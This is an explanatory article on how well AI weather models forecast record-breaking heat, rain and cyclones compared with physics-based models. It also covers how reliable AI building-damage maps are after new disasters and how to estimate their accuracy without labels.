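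A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and forecasts the following days by solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model is a neural network that turns the present state into a forecast for six or twelve hours later, then repeats the step to forecast further ahead. Engineers usually train it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that such a network produces a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, though most still take their starting state from a physics-based system.

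The equations in traditional weather models have no special boundary at a historical record, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record*, but a neural network may have one. Sebastian Engelke, a statistician at the University of Geneva, says in Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range of" their training data. Because a record is by definition outside the past range for its location, it is a natural test of extrapolation. Records are also common enough for researchers to measure the failure rate in novel conditions instead of guessing it.

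### Withholding the strongest storms

Researchers can also create a novel condition by deleting every example of it from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data lack it. The team trained separate versions of NVIDIA's FourCastNet weather model on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had no cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, anywhere in the world. A third lacked them only in the North Atlantic, and a fourth only in the western Pacific. The team then tested the versions on the Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023, which had sustained winds of at least 157 miles an hour.

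All versions forecast the world's weather about equally well. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. The versions trained without strong cyclones in just one ocean basin could still forecast Category 5 storms there with some skill, because they had transferred what they learned from other basins.

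The global scores did not show this difference. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If the average error at those points matched the global average, doubling it would raise the global average by about 0.5%.

The experiment was also harsh, because removing Categories 3 to 5 left training storms with winds of at most about 110 miles an hour, far below the 157 in the test. Current models train on many Category 4 and 5 storms, so a forecaster will rarely face such a wide gap. FourCastNet is an early model, too. The result shows that a learned model can perform well on average while being unable to forecast the worst storms, but it doesn't measure how large the shortfall is in today's models.

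### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, killed five people and caused insured losses of about 3 billion dollars. ERA5 shows 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box of 100 by 100 kilometres around the city. The highest value in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Yet five days ahead, GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, both forecast a peak of more than 50 mm. A third AI model, FuXi, forecast the right time and place but only about 25 mm.

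*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways a model could forecast rainfall nearly twice the local maximum. It could extrapolate from weaker storms around Dubai, or it could use stronger storms of the same type from other regions, which the paper calls translocation. Such storms existed, and the heaviest in the northern mid-latitudes had brought 126 mm in 12 hours, so Dubai's was only a "regional" gray swan. A "global" one would be more intense than any similar event anywhere in the training data.

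To test whether GraphCast was extrapolating from local storms, the team continued its training on altered data. They capped the rain from every storm of this type outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours and left Dubai's data unchanged. If GraphCast had been extrapolating from local storms, the cap should have made no difference. Instead, its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. It still placed the winds and pressure correctly, and its global accuracy over 72 test dates barely changed.

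This is good evidence that the Dubai forecast depended on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the cap both hides heavy storms and creates false examples in which a very wet storm drops only 30 mm. The model may have learned the cap from those examples. Deleting the storms and retraining from scratch would avoid this problem, but Sun and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation for GraphCast.

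Models did not always forecast heavy rain well, even when their training data included strong examples from elsewhere. The five heaviest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023 peaked at roughly 90 to 100 mm, below the training maximum of 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Two likely causes are rarity and smoothing. A model that forecasts a downpour 50 kilometres from where it falls is penalised twice in training, once for rain that did not come and once for rain it missed, so it learns to spread the rain thinly. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai support the smoothing explanation. Their peak was 44 mm one day ahead and 25 mm five days ahead, although the storm was equally unprecedented in both cases.

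ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately. The case therefore shows that AI models can sometimes forecast locally unprecedented rain, but not that they do so better than physics-based models.

### The records of 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted record temperatures and winds in 2020. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and treated any 2020 value beyond these as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one cell at one time, so a single heatwave can contribute thousands.

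They then compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather conditions, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking events, HRES did better at almost every lead time (the time between a forecast's start and the moment it describes). The AI models forecast too few records, and the records they did forecast were too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

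The AI models also tended to fail on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. Agreement among three AI models is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Engelke said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology statement (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

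### An average against a single run

Wessel and colleagues reply that this comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. Engineers train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this best is the average of all the outcomes still possible, whereas an HRES forecast is a simulation of one outcome.

Suppose the record in some town is 40°C, and that on each of ten days the temperature has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and otherwise reaches 37°C. The average is 38.5°C. A model trained to minimize squared error will forecast 38.5°C every day and never forecast a record, although about three will occur. A single realistic run gives 42°C on about three of the ten days, so it has roughly the right number of records, though not always on the right days. Averaging also weakens the extremes in physics-based forecasts. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) describes a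 case in which the average of ECMWF's ensemble missed a hurricane's strength and position because it blended several possible tracks.

The argument explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but not, by itself, why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. In the example, the averaged forecast is 3.5 degrees too low on every record day. A single run with no extra information about which days will be hot is exactly right on 30% of those days and 5 degrees too low on the rest, so it is also 3.5 degrees too low on average. Its root-mean-square error, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, is about 4.2 degrees, compared with 3.5 for the averaged forecast.

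A single run can therefore do best on record days only if it contains real information about which days will be hot or is biased towards heat. A forecast of 42°C every day would be perfect on the three record days and 5 degrees wrong on the other seven. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. If a score counts only the days when an extreme occurred, forecasters can improve it by exaggerating.

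Zhang and colleagues were aware of the dilemma, so they also used measures that count false alarms and repeated the error comparison on events chosen by the forecasts instead of by the outcome. HRES still performed better than the AI models. Two later analyses are less favourable to it. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that HRES forecasts records much more often than the AI models do, but that all the models contain similar information about extremes. Their ranking therefore depends on how heavily a score penalises false alarms compared with misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical recalibration to every model's output and finds that GraphCast and FuXi are then more informative than HRES in most settings, including for records. However, Wessel and colleagues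 describe this recalibration as "in-sample", meaning that it was fitted to the same cases used for scoring, which cannot be done before a disaster.

Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single-valued forecasts for 2020 and found that rankings can also reverse when only the dataset used as the truth changes. The evidence from 2020 is a strong reason not to base warnings of record-breaking events on an AI model's single averaged forecast. It does not settle whether the model lacks the necessary information or whether averaging merely hides it.

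### Scoring a range of outcomes

A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same period. The forecasts, called members, differ slightly in their starting state or in the model itself. If the existing record is 40°C and 15 of 50 members exceed it, the forecast probability of a new record is 30%. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (50 members) with two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 (64 members) and WeatherGen (56 members).

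The usual score for such probabilities is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If three records occur in the ten days of the example, the scores are as follows.

| Probability forecast every day | Score on a record day | Score on another day | Average over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
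| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

A forecast of 100% scores best if only record days are counted, but over all ten days the true probability of 30% does. Such a score is called proper because a forecaster can expect the best result only by stating the true probability.

A good Brier score doesn't guarantee that the probabilities of extremes are right, so Wessel and colleagues also checked calibration in the tail. Tail calibration requires that records occur as often as forecast and that the margins by which they exceed the old records follow the forecast distribution. In the example, ten forecasts of 20% imply two records. If three occur, the ratio of observed to forecast records is 1.5, and the forecast probabilities were too low. An ensemble can be well calibrated over all temperatures and still fail this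 check, since records are too few to affect the overall result.

The study covers heat records on land in 2022, measured against 1979 to 2017. The third column of results shows the physics ensemble after a standard statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services use.

| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Physics ensemble, corrected | Physics ensemble, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records above every member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |
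| Observed ÷ forecast records, three days ahead | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Better Brier score than raw physics, three days ahead | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |

The gap between 39–45% and 9–17% overstates the advantage of AI, because the corrected physics ensemble misses as few records as WeatherNext 2. The corrected ensemble does so partly by forecasting too many records. The miss rate does not reflect these false alarms because it covers only records that occurred. WeatherNext 2 combines a low miss rate with nearly the right number of forecast records, so it also leads on the Brier score. For a weather service that already corrects its forecasts, the gain from AI is smaller than the raw figures suggest, but still substantial.

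The European heatwave of July 2022 illustrates the raw physics ensemble's weakness. Four and a half days ahead, all the models gave similar forecasts for London on 19 July. Closer to the day, the physics ensemble's forecasts clustered more tightly around a temperature that was too low, and at 36 and 12 hours ahead the observed temperature was higher than every member's forecast. The AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. They weren't always better, since their early forecasts for Brussels were too hot.

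### How far the reply holds

Wessel and colleagues tested one year and one variable, temperature, which is smoother in space and time than rain or wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues add cold and wind, and they also measure each value's depth, which is its margin beyond the old record divided by the local standard deviation of monthly extremes. If the old record is 40°C and the standard deviation is 1.5°C, a temperature of 43°C has a depth of 2. The four AI ensembles they tested beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at almost every depth and lead time, and their advantage on heat grew with depth. Their advantage on wind shrank for deeper records and longer lead times.

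That result is the opposite of a soft ceiling for heat, and it is the best answer so far to Zhang and colleagues' finding that errors grow with the margin. But it covers only 2022, and that year's hundreds of thousands of record values may come from a few dozen weather systems.

A more basic objection is that many of these records may not be novel for the models. Both studies define a record for a particular place and calendar month. A record temperature for a town in March may be ordinary there in May, and 40°C is unprecedented in London but familiar in hotter parts of the world. Much of what the studies measure could therefore be transfer, the ability Sun and colleagues found, rather than extrapolation. Wessel and colleagues also counted records from 2017 onwards, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 they used was trained on data up to 2021. Some of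 its "records" may therefore have had precedents in the training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this overlap by counting from 2021.

This objection hardly matters to a forecaster in London, because a good forecast by transfer is as useful as one by extrapolation. It does matter for a heatwave hotter than any of its kind anywhere. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out failure in such a case, and they recommend investigating it with experiments that withhold training data. The existing cyclone experiment used an older model, and neither study tested the newer ensembles this way.

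Which heat records were set in 2022 depends on the dataset. By Wessel and colleagues' definition, ERA5 contains 622,799 and ECMWF's operational data contain 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Models tend to do best on the kind of data they were trained on, so the choice of dataset can also affect how they compare. The AI ensembles clearly outperformed the physics ensemble when scored against the operational data. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

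To resolve this, the team checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again had the better Brier score for records, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But 50–52% of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. A grid cell averages over an area, and a thermometer in a sheltered valley can be much hotter than that average. The AI ensembles therefore kept their advantage at the stations, but their miss rate was much higher than the earlier 9–17%. Warnings for a specific town still need local correction, whichever model is used.

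### Tropical cyclones

Cyclones are a harder case than heat because their damage depends on a small core of very strong wind. Chalumeau and colleagues examined 178 cyclones from 2021–2023 and 2025 with winds that reached at least 64 knots, the threshold for Category 1. They compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble by the probability each assigned to the storm's actual position.

In the 2025 season, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, outperformed the physics ensemble on about 90% of the 41 qualifying storms. An operational version of GenCast, another Google model, did so on 78%. In the earlier seasons, GenCast outperformed the physics ensemble on 68% of 106 storms. Both AI models in the 2025 comparison underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, and their ensemble spread was not well calibrated. The physics ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10% of the reference.

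The weak winds may come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and the intensities in the AI forecasts resemble those in ERA5. The models also reproduced the link between strong wind and low central pressure almost as closely as the operational data, so they have not simply learned to produce unrealistic storms. Better training examples seem to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a model whose training data also includes a database of historical cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, it gained a day or more of lead time over leading operational models for both track and intensity.

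WeatherNext Cyclones can run ensembles of up to 1,000 members. If an outcome has a probability of 1% and the members are independent, a 50-member ensemble will contain no example of it about 60% of the time, while a 1,000-member ensemble will almost always contain several. Adding members does not help if the model cannot produce the outcome at all.

Chalumeau and colleagues selected only storms that had formed and grown strong, so their study could not measure false alarms. A model can also predict tracks well on average but fail in rare cases. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted tracks more accurately than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but less accurately when typhoons turned suddenly, as Khanun did in 2023. Pangu-Weather gives a single forecast, and newer ensembles may handle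 such turns better, but an average over 41 storms would not show whether they do.

### Running both kinds side by side

Present evidence gives forecasters good reason to rely on the newer AI ensembles for the probability of record heat or cold and for cyclone tracks. Forecasts of peak winds need correction or a specialised model. For extreme rain, a forecast of 50 mm from a model like GraphCast does not rule out 90 mm. The cyclone experiment gives a specific reason to distrust forecasts of events with no comparable example in the training data, even if the model's daily scores are excellent.

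The physics-based model is the natural fallback in that last case. Its equations remain valid in unprecedented weather, but the raw ensemble still missed around two-fifths of the heat records of 2022. Zhang and colleagues recommend funding and running both kinds of model in parallel, which is sound advice even for someone who fully accepts the reply by Wessel and colleagues.

The benefit of adding a physics ensemble to an AI ensemble depends on how often both miss the same records. If the physics ensemble misses 42% of records and the AI ensemble misses 13%, both would miss about 5% if their misses were independent. If the physics ensemble also missed every record that the AI ensemble missed, both would miss 13%, and the physics ensemble would catch nothing extra. Wessel and colleagues don't report the overlap. It is probably larger than chance would produce, because all the forecasts in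 their main comparison started from ECMWF's estimates of the present state of the atmosphere, and an error there affects both kinds of model. Still, a second AI model with the same training data would probably add less than a physics-based one.

Issuing a warning whenever either ensemble predicts dangerous weather would reduce misses but add false alarms. Calibrated probabilities allow a better rule, which is to act when the probability exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of a precaution and L is the loss it prevents. A city that can prevent 20 units of harm by spending one on cooling centres should open them when the probability exceeds 5%. An island that can prevent only three units by spending one on evacuation should wait until it exceeds 33%. If the raw physics ensemble gives a 4% chance of record heat, but records occur 1.48 times as often as it forecasts, the real chance is about 6%.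 The city should then open its centres, although the uncorrected forecast is below its 5% threshold.

Forecasters can also combine AI and physics-based models. Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to a weighted average of other models substantially improved its forecasts. A review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), describes work on the July 2023 floods in North China, in which Pangu-Weather supplied the large-scale weather conditions at the edges of a detailed regional physics model. Forecasts of rain above 400 mm were then useful 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when a global physics-based model supplied these conditions. Physics-based models might also generate the training examples that AI models lack, by simulating possible storms that have not yet occurred. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh's team is working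 on a feedback loop between the two kinds of model for rare events.

If one ensemble shows record rain and the other doesn't, the forecaster can search the archive for similar storms in other regions. For Dubai, that search would have found storms with up to twice the rain, a reason to take GraphCast's forecast of 50 mm seriously. If she finds none, she should give the physics ensemble more weight and treat both sets of probabilities as less certain than they look. She will know within days which ensemble was closer, whereas people who map damage after an earthquake may have to estimate a model's accuracy without any confirmed answers.

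## Damage maps made by AI after a new disaster

Relief agencies need to know within hours or days which buildings a disaster has damaged. In that time, an AI model can grade the damage to hundreds of thousands of buildings from satellite or drone images, but the type of disaster, the region and the style of building may all be absent from its training data. Until inspectors reach the buildings, users of the map can check the model's accuracy on earlier disasters outside its training data and try to estimate its accuracy on the new one on the first day.

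### How a model grades buildings

In the usual method, software first finds the buildings, either from an existing map of building outlines or by tracing them on an image taken before the disaster. A neural network then grades the damage to each building, using the part of an image taken after the disaster that lies in and around the building's outline.

*xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset that many researchers still use to train and test these networks. The dataset covers 19 disasters, including hurricanes, earthquakes, wildfires, floods and volcanic eruptions. It has 850,736 building outlines, apparently one from before the disaster and one from after for each building, because the published damage grades add up to exactly half that number. Annotators gave each building one of four grades: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed. About three-quarters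 had no damage. Experts from NASA, the California Air National Guard and FEMA, the US disaster agency, checked random samples and found 2–3% of the grades wrong.

The scale is vaguer than that low error rate suggests. "Water surrounding structure" counts as minor damage, while "surrounded by water/mud" counts as major. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that flood damage labels therefore depend partly on a building's surroundings. Two careful people could easily grade the same flooded house differently, and studies that reduce the four grades to "damaged" and "undamaged" often split them between minor and major.

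### Testing on a disaster the model has not seen

Gupta and colleagues set aside a fifth of the images for testing, but *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) notes that these images come from disasters that are also in the training data. The network has therefore already trained on other streets from the same disaster, often with the same kinds of roof and the same light. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) warns that a network can then learn patterns specific to one place or event. The test measures how well the network could finish a map that people had already mostly labelled, but there are no labels on the first day of a new disaster.

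A more realistic test withholds a whole disaster from training, much as Sun and colleagues withheld strong cyclones from a weather model. Hasan and Yeum (2026), in *Keep Your Friends Close, and the Right Neighbours Closer*, ran both kinds of test on the same three models. They scored them with F1, which combines precision (the share of buildings given a grade that deserve it) and recall (the share of buildings deserving a grade that get it):

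F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the four grades, so the rarer grades count as much as "no damage". Hasan and Yeum also tested the models on Hurricane Ida, using a separate dataset.

| Macro-F1 of a model that uses | New images of known disasters | Withheld disasters | Hurricane Ida |
|---|---|---|---|
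| Each building alone | 0.822 | 0.433 | 0.275 |
| Neighbouring buildings too | 0.841 | 0.453 | 0.295 |
| Neighbours, weighted by type of disaster | 0.873 | 0.503 | 0.335 |

The columns cover different buildings, so not all of the drop comes from the disasters being new to the models. Still, the drop is far larger than the difference between the models. The best model's scores on withheld disasters ranged from 0.445 for volcanoes to 0.548 for earthquakes. The earthquake score is surprising because xBD contains only one earthquake, so the model had trained on none.

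The gap is smaller on *BRIGHT* (2025), a dataset that combines ordinary images with radar. Models are scored on the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the damage grades. They typically reached 48–52% on the standard split and averaged below 40% on disasters not seen in training.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, report results for individual events. They trained a model on 14 xBD disasters, reduced the damage grades to damaged and undamaged, and tested it on three withheld disasters and two of the January 2025 Los Angeles fires. They then adapted it to each event using a small number of its buildings that people had labelled as damaged.

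| Event | Accuracy, unadapted | F1, unadapted | F1, adapted | Local labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joplin tornado | 71% | 39% | 92% | 400 |
| Lower Puna eruption | 78% | 30% | 83% | 400 |
| Santa Rosa wildfires | 68% | 41% | 91% | 400 |
| Eaton Fire | 86% | 0.5% | 93% | 50 |
| Palisades Fire | 35% | 0.1% | 83% | 50 |

The unadapted model did far worse on the two Los Angeles fires than on the Joplin tornado, even though it had trained on four other wildfires, including one in the same county, and on no tornadoes. Images of a new disaster can therefore be unfamiliar to a model that has trained on the same type of disaster.

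At both fires, the unadapted model marked practically every building as undamaged. In the Eaton area, where 14% of the 26,280 buildings were damaged, it was still 86% accurate despite finding almost no damage. In the Palisades area, where 65% of the 7,799 buildings were damaged, it was 35% accurate.

Adaptation without any local labels is less reliable. One such method reached an F1 of 76% at Lower Puna but 24% at Santa Rosa, where the model it was meant to improve scored 41%.

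The results for the two fires may slightly overstate the adapted model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues took their reference labels from a map made by Microsoft's AI, which experts reviewed and corrected. An expert who starts from an AI map may miss some of its errors, and another AI model could make the same ones. *Towards Label-Efficient Geospatial Foundation Model Adaptation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which covers the same fires, left out buildings whose condition was still ambiguous after review, which makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than the real task.

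### Drones at Hurricanes Debby and Helene

In 2024 a team from Texas A&M University used an AI model to assess building damage from drone images during the response to two hurricanes in Florida. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes this as the first operational use of such a model. The team had trained the model on 17,624 buildings from six disasters and tested it on 4,092 buildings from four others. Its macro-F1 on the test was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing.

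A state drone team photographed rural areas, and the researchers ran the model remotely. It graded the damage to 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. Before passing the results to emergency managers, the researchers checked them all by hand, which would not be possible for 400,000 buildings.

Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Research Directions* that the worst failure began with a poor wireless connection at Dekle Beach. To save time, the images were sent at about 25 cm per pixel, a much lower resolution than that of the images the model had trained on. The researchers, who knew the training data, judged the resulting damage grades invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution images, 83% of the grades changed.

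Misplaced outlines caused errors too. At Dekle Beach they didn't line up with the photographs, and correcting them changed 39% of the grades. Wang and colleagues had a related problem at Lower Puna, where their adapted model's F1 fell from 83% to 61% when software traced the outlines. Tests that supply perfect outlines don't measure this source of error.

Running the model was also far from the slowest step. Images typically took about a day to reach the researchers, and in one case someone had to carry them out in person. Some managers couldn't open the specialised map files, so the team added spreadsheets with street addresses.

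The study of these problems doesn't measure accuracy against ground inspections, and the team had not yet measured whether the maps improved any decision. The practitioners they trained afterwards asked only one question about the model's performance and cared more about whether its output fitted their existing work. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), a related study of a road-damage model at the same hurricanes, found that practitioners immediately inspected roads marked as damaged but largely ignored roads marked as clear, so they could tolerate false alarms much better than misses. This seems a sensible way to work, but nobody is likely to notice a miss.

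### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck western Jamaica in late October 2025. The UN Satellite Centre used an AI system developed with Google to give preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings, according to UN Global Pulse, the UN innovation group that leads the project. The UN Development Programme used the resulting maps to estimate the amount and location of debris. It completed its assessment within days instead of weeks and put the total at more than 4.8 million tonnes. The prime minister referred to the analysis in a briefing to parliament.

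UNOSAT compared the system's output with damage maps analysts had made by hand. The similarity score (r², where 1 means identical maps) was between 0.84 and 0.94. UN Global Pulse considers a score above 0.8 good enough for operational use.

That is useful evidence that the AI found damage in the right areas, but weaker evidence about the amount. If r² here is a squared correlation, as the description suggests, a map that showed exactly half the damage in every district would still score 1, and a debris estimate based on it could be far too low. The comparison also combines buildings into areas, so it can't show how often the AI grades a single house correctly. Analysts also work from images, so they may miss the same hidden damage as the AI.

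A second AI map, Microsoft AI for Good Lab's *Hurricane Melissa* (2025), came out on 31 October. The medical aid group Direct Relief used it to show which hospitals and clinics were probably damaged. Direct Relief's *Using Technology to Measure Power Outages, Critical Infrastructure Damage After Hurricane Melissa* (2025) describes buildings that "may be damaged", which is appropriate wording for a map of this kind. A false alarm about a clinic leads to an unnecessary phone call or visit.

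### When people disagree about the damage

All of these tests compare a model with human grades, mostly from images. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, asked whether such grades depend on the kind of image. They compared human grades from drone and satellite images for the same 15,814 buildings hit by three hurricanes, using xBD's scale for both. The two grades differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite grades showed at least 20% less damage.

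This is about ten times the 2–3% error rate that the experts found in xBD. The experts were probably judging whether a grade fitted the image, which is easier than judging whether it fitted the building. Drone images are sharper and may well be closer to the truth, but Manzini and colleagues had no ground inspections to confirm this, and neither drone nor satellite images show water damage inside a house.

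After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people in Lake Charles, Louisiana, graded damage to houses from drone images instead of inspecting the houses in person. According to a US National Academies report cited by Manzini and colleagues, some of the grades were wrong, repairable houses were demolished as a result, and the agencies involved then rejected remote inspections for future disasters. No AI was involved, but a model that reproduced those grades perfectly would have had a test accuracy of 100% and led to the same demolitions.

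### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Statisticians have several methods for estimating a model's accuracy on new data before anyone has labelled it. Each one replaces the missing labels with an assumption. The Palisades Fire, where the unadapted model marked nearly everything as undamaged, is a good case for testing these methods.

Importance weighting reuses labelled buildings from old disasters and gives more weight to those that resemble the new ones. In the notation used earlier for errors under the old mix P and the new mix Q, the estimate is

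error under Q = E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where w(X) is how many times more common an image X is under Q than under P. Analysts usually estimate w by training a second program to tell old images from new ones. The method assumes that the same image calls for the same grade in both disasters, and that every kind of building in the new disaster also occurs in the old data.

There may also be too few similar buildings. Suppose that of 1,000 old buildings, ten have a weight of 50 each and the rest 0.5 each. The effective sample size is (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which is about 39, so the estimate is roughly as uncertain as one from 39 labelled buildings. If the new images come from a different sensor or a very different city, the second program may separate old from new perfectly, which makes the weights useless.

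A simpler version works if only the share of damaged buildings has changed. Suppose a model finds 80% of damaged buildings in old disasters and wrongly flags 5% of undamaged ones. If d is the share of buildings damaged in the new disaster, the share it flags is

s = 0.80d + 0.05(1 − d)

If the model flags 35% of the buildings, the damaged share d must be 40%, and the model's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.60, or 89%. This calculation assumes that damage looks the same as before, but Wang and colleagues argue that the share and the appearance of damage usually change together. If a model with these invented rates had flagged nothing at Palisades, the calculation would give d = −7%. That is impossible, so the analyst would know that the assumption had failed. The analyst would get no such warning if the model had flagged 35% of buildings for the wrong reasons.

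Miller and colleagues (2021) took a different approach in *Accuracy on the Line*. They measured many models on familiar and on shifted data, and found that the two accuracies often lie close to a straight line once both scales are stretched near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With a and b, one can predict another model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data. The pattern held for satellite images of land use, among other things, but was weaker for tissue images from different hospitals.

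The three models that Hasan and Yeum tested fit the idea well, even without the stretching and with F1 in place of accuracy. For withheld disasters, a line through the first two models' scores predicts 0.487 for the third, which scored 0.503. For Hurricane Ida, a second line predicts 0.329, and the third model scored 0.335. But three related models from one laboratory are a weak test. The two lines also differ widely. A score of 0.822 on known disasters corresponds to 0.433 on the withheld disasters and 0.275 on Hurricane Ida, so the line for a new disaster is unknown until someone labels some of its buildings.

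Baek and colleagues (2022) showed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the line can be estimated without labels, from how often two neural networks give the same answer. When accuracies lie on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks tend to lie on a line with nearly the same a and b. Suppose one pair agrees on 84% of buildings from old disasters and 69% from the new one, and another pair agrees on 93% and 80%. The line through these points has a = 0.72 and b = −0.22, so a network with an accuracy of 90% on old disasters should reach about 76% on the new one. In practice, an analyst would use many pairs and check that their agreement rates form a line.

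The method assumes that networks make different errors on new data, but at Palisades they made nearly the same ones. Wang and colleagues trained the unadapted model three times, and judging from the scores, all three versions marked almost every building as undamaged. They must have agreed on more than 99% of buildings, though their accuracy was 35%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg and colleagues, 2022) uses a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new data. If a model is right about 850 of 1,000 buildings from earlier disasters, the analyst finds the confidence level that exactly 850 of its answers exceed. If only 620 of 1,000 answers exceed the same level in the new disaster, the estimated accuracy is 62%. This works as long as confidence falls in step with accuracy. It fails if the model is confidently wrong, as it might be about a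 burnt house whose remains resemble a flat grey roof. Garg and colleagues stress that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

These estimates take almost no effort to compute and are worth having, mainly because a bad result is a good reason to stop. A good result is much less informative, because the Palisades model could have produced one. In the Florida deployments, people checked the models' output. Manzini, Perali and Murphy leave methods for flagging likely model errors to future work and regard human oversight as the only practical safeguard for now.

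### A hundred labels on the first day

A small random sample needs no assumption about how the new disaster differs from the old ones. Suppose an analyst picks 100 of the 26,280 buildings in the Eaton area at random, grades them from the images, and finds that the map is right about 86 of them. If a is the accuracy in the sample and n its size, the usual 95% interval is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n) = 0.86 ± 0.07

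or 79% to 93%. Wilson's version of the formula, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 78% to 91%. The number of buildings in the whole area hardly matters, so 100 labels would tell the analyst about as much in a city of a million buildings.

| Random labels | 95% interval if 86% are right | Damaged buildings in the sample | Work at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78–91% | about 14 | 1 h 40 min |
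| 400 | 82–89% | about 57 | 6 h 40 min |
| 1,600 | 84–88% | about 228 | 26 h 40 min |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as much labelling, and labelling the whole area would take 438 hours at the same pace. The first hundred labels are therefore by far the most useful for the time they take, provided the analyst looks at more than the overall accuracy.

The unadapted model at the Eaton Fire would typically have scored 86 out of 100. But the sample would have contained about 14 damaged buildings, and the model would have missed all of them. If it misses 14 out of 14, we can be 95% confident that it finds fewer than 19% of damaged buildings. In less than two hours, the analyst would know that the map was useless for finding damage, despite its overall accuracy.

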